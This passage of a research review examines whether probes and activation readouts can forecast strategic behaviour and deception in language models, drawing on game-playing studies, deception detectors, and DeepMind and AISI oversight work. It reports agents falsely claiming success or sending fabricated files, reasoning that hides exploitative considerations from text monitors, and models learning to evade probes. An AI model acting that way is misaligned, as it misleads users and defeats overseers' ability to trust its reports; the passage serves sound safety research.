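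To forecast strategic behaviour, developers would need to monitor the connection from belief to action as well as the belief itself. They could repeat the steering experiment at each checkpoint and record how far a fixed change in the belief shifts the model's choice. The model's weights may offer another measure. An informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that the connections from a feature (an internal pattern that corresponds to a concept) to later parts of the network predict whether the feature will steer the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes as preliminary, and nobody seems to have applied the idea to beliefs across training.

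### Better play without better predictions

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separated inferring an opponent's beliefs from using them in a game of hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, each player chooses one of two actions. The seeker gains a point if the actions match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The opponents were computer programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. One of the hardest, ToM2, models how the other player learns.

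Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 13.5 points per match to ToM2 as seeker and 14.4 as hider. After fine-tuning on examples of good moves, it averaged a gain of 2.3 points as seeker and a loss of only 1.2 as hider. A second version, which learned to write down the opponent's likely move before choosing its own, also improved.

The second version's predictions of the opponent's next move remained poor. On recorded matches, their mean squared error was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50%. Poor estimates can still lead to the right choice, because any estimate on the same side of 50% leads to the same choice. A seeker should play 1 whether it thinks the probability that the opponent will play 1 is 0.55 or 0.95.

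This result means that developers can't infer opponent modelling from a rising score. The model could still hold a more accurate belief internally, because Xie and colleagues examined what it produced when asked for predictions and beliefs, and in Sobotka's games such answers were usually less accurate than probes. Scores also did not rise with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 72-billion-parameter model lost more points to ToM2 than the 3-billion-parameter model did, in both roles.

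GPT-5.4 had a different weakness, which was estimating what the program believed. The researchers showed the model recorded matches and asked what the program expected GPT-5.4's side to do next, and then what the program itself would do. GPT-5.4 favoured the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it used its own estimate of the program's belief, and in 96.3% when the researchers supplied the true belief. Its estimates were less accurate than answering 50% every time.

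GPT-5.4 could therefore use a correct belief but had trouble inferring one. The open models in the matrix games had accurate beliefs but used them badly, and writing those beliefs into the prompt changed their actions without reliably raising their payoffs. The two studies used different games and measured different beliefs, so the contrast may not come from the models. Still, if a stronger belief signal reflects better inference, it could lead to better play almost at once in a model that already uses the beliefs it is given, but might change very little in a model like Llama.

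### Beliefs that form during reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it acts can build up a belief it did not have after reading the prompt. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed this process in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. The model played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

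The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after every sentence and recorded the probabilities it gave to five possible strategies for the opponent and to its own two actions. The table compares the model's state before and after reasoning for three of the opponents.

| Opponent | Correctly identified, before and after | Probability of best action, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
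| Plays at random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| Copies the model's last move | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

Defecting is the best response to an opponent who always cooperates, because that opponent never retaliates. The model usually settled on a view of the opponent's strategy about 40% of the way through its reasoning and chose its own action only near the end. By the middle rounds, it had typically recognised the opponent as harmless and begun to exploit it, which is a simple form of strategic behaviour.

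Recognizing the opponent's strategy explains only part of the model's defection. Against the random player, the model rarely identified the strategy but still defected most of the time, which happened to be the best choice. The same tendency led to worse results against the opponent that copied its last move, where mutual cooperation yields a higher score. The model often came to identify this opponent as one that always defects, and reasoning made its choice worse.

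In 94.6% of the rounds where the model finally misidentified the copying opponent, it had favoured the right answer earlier. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interpret this as the model abandoning correct beliefs. The percentage alone is weak evidence of that, because a model that wavered among five options during long reasoning would also favour the right one at some point.

A measurement taken at the end of the prompt would have suggested that the model did not represent its opponent as a constant cooperator. Most circuit studies of belief tracking use questions that a model answers immediately, but a pretraining checkpoint may have the necessary parts and be unable to combine them over hundreds of words. Training for reasoning could then produce opponent modelling that no single-step test had detected. Researchers should therefore repeat their probes during the reasoning as well as before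 it.

Reasoning may also help connect beliefs to actions. Sobotka and colleagues let GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason before answering. These models mostly lacked the preference for a particular letter, and their stated beliefs stayed consistent with the evidence for longer. But they differ from the open models in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The written reasoning is also an incomplete record. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that converts activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce. In one round, "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens before the model wrote it. In 74% of rounds, words related to exploitation appeared in the readout but never in the text. The test was lenient, since a word counted if it was among the top 20 candidates at any point, but the result suggests that a monitor reading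 only the text could miss relevant considerations.

### Predicting a lie before the agent tells it

Internal signals can already help predict deception by a model that is capable of it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not complete honestly, for example because a download tool was missing or a file did not exist. They did not tell the model to deceive. It reported the problem in some runs, but in others it guessed, invented a file or claimed success.

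For each run, the researchers identified the first step that revealed whether it would be honest or deceptive. They averaged the model's activations over all earlier steps and trained a detector to compare a new run with 750 honest and 750 deceptive ones. On 500 other runs, the detector predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.894. When they also excluded the last seven steps before the revealing step, the AUROC was 0.904.

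The second figure comes only from runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one, and these long runs mostly came from two of the five kinds of task, so the signal may not be as strong seven steps earlier in other runs. The results are less favourable when steps are counted from the start of a run. The average AUROC was 0.512 after one step, which is close to chance, and 0.80 after ten. The researchers did not retrain the detectors for these early steps, so some information might have been present in a form the detectors could not pick up.

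Li and colleagues then steered the flagged runs towards honesty by adding the average difference between honest and deceptive activations. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive without steering, 121 became honest and 7 broke down. But the detector had also flagged 48 of the 250 honest runs, and steering made 13 of those 48 deceptive.

The paper does not compare the detector with a monitor that reads the agent's messages and tool results up to the same step. Such a monitor might also detect that a search was going badly and that the agent had started looking for shortcuts. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the advance warning required access to the activations.

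This kind of warning comes some steps before an act, early enough to stop one agent on one task, but a capability forecast has to come before the model can perform such acts at all. At that stage there are no deceptive runs to train a detector on, and a detector from an older model may not work on the new one. The labels also describe the agent's actions rather than its intentions, so the signal could reflect a habit of claiming success instead of a plan to mislead the user.

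The difference matters when choosing which mechanism to watch. *AgentDecept* found false reports in several recent models on everyday tasks. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. If that report was only a stock phrase, this form of deception could appear in models with weak belief tracking, and watching a belief-tracking circuit would give no warning of it.

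### What post-training can add

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, but post-training can reward it for winning a game, completing a task or pleasing a user. Any of these rewards could encourage the model to use what it knows about others. *AgentDecept* gives an example of how a reward could favour deception. A user asked an agent to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent said so, while another created its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported success. The second agent scored higher on task completion. Reinforcement learning on that score would make such false reports more likely.

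Post-training can also teach a model to exploit one kind of opponent without making it a better strategist in general. Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to play hide-and-seek. Against a program that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one, it won 38.3 points per match as seeker, out of a possible 50. Against ToM2 it won 1.0, and against GPT-5.4 it lost 8.6. There is no score from before this training, but the differences between opponents show that the resulting skill was narrow, and testing against only the simplest program would have overstated it.

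These changes may barely alter the circuits that formed during pretraining. If a model already tracks beliefs, a reward could change only how later layers use them. A model may also learn a profitable response to its opponent's moves without using the opponent's beliefs. Instruction tuning and later training change false-belief scores and evaluation awareness, so a forecast that ends with the last pretraining checkpoint could become outdated within a short stage of training that takes comparatively little compute.

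Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour, is a more troubling case. Some researchers have reported that the model's internal representations change suddenly as the misalignment emerges, which would be a natural warning sign. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found no reproducible internal transition that consistently predicted when the misalignment would begin.

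The same experiments show how easily a sudden change can come from the data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, mainly because the responses differed in length. Once *An Emergent Mirage* equalised the lengths while preserving the content, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This fits with Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, which detected dangerous checkpoints reliably but usually not before the behaviour had changed. For now, frequent tests during fine-tuning are a safer basis for action than a characteristic internal jump.

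### What developers use now

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind describes basing its decisions about dangerous capabilities on a model's behaviour. Under this approach, the company sets capability thresholds at which somebody could misuse a model to cause severe harm, then links each threshold to a score on a set of tasks. If a model scores lower, the developers can argue that it lacks the capability and needs no special safeguards. They forecast when a model will reach the threshold to decide how early to prepare those safeguards.

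A gap between beliefs and actions would weaken such an argument for strategic abilities. Llama 3.1 70B would get a mediocre score on the matrix games, although its activations already contain most of what it needs to play well. More training might raise the score quickly. The approach also assumes that general capabilities will not jump far ahead if computing power and research effort increase gradually. That could be true of capabilities overall but false for a single ability that lacks only its last component. An internal signal could show which low scores deserve a second test after fine-tuning or with more time to reason.

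The Google DeepMind paper treats deception as a form of misalignment and proposes better oversight, training and monitoring to counter it. It cautions against using a monitor's output as a training signal, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of abandoning it. The same risk would apply to a belief-tracking alarm. If developers adjusted training until the alarm stopped, the information might still be in the model, but somewhere the probe could no longer read it.

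Developers also use internal signals to investigate models they have already trained. Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with its misalignment tests of that model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites this research as an influence on his team's more practical direction. Anthropic also describes methods that translate a model's internal activity into plain language, which make dishonest reasoning easier to detect. For one of these methods, it trained Claude to produce the translations itself.

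The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines whether oversight can keep up with more capable models. Translated activations could help researchers forecast strategic behaviour as well as oversee models. Researchers could run the same translation tools on successive checkpoints and count how often the translations mention what another agent knows. They would first have to show that the translations stay accurate as the model changes, and that the count rises before strategic behaviour does.
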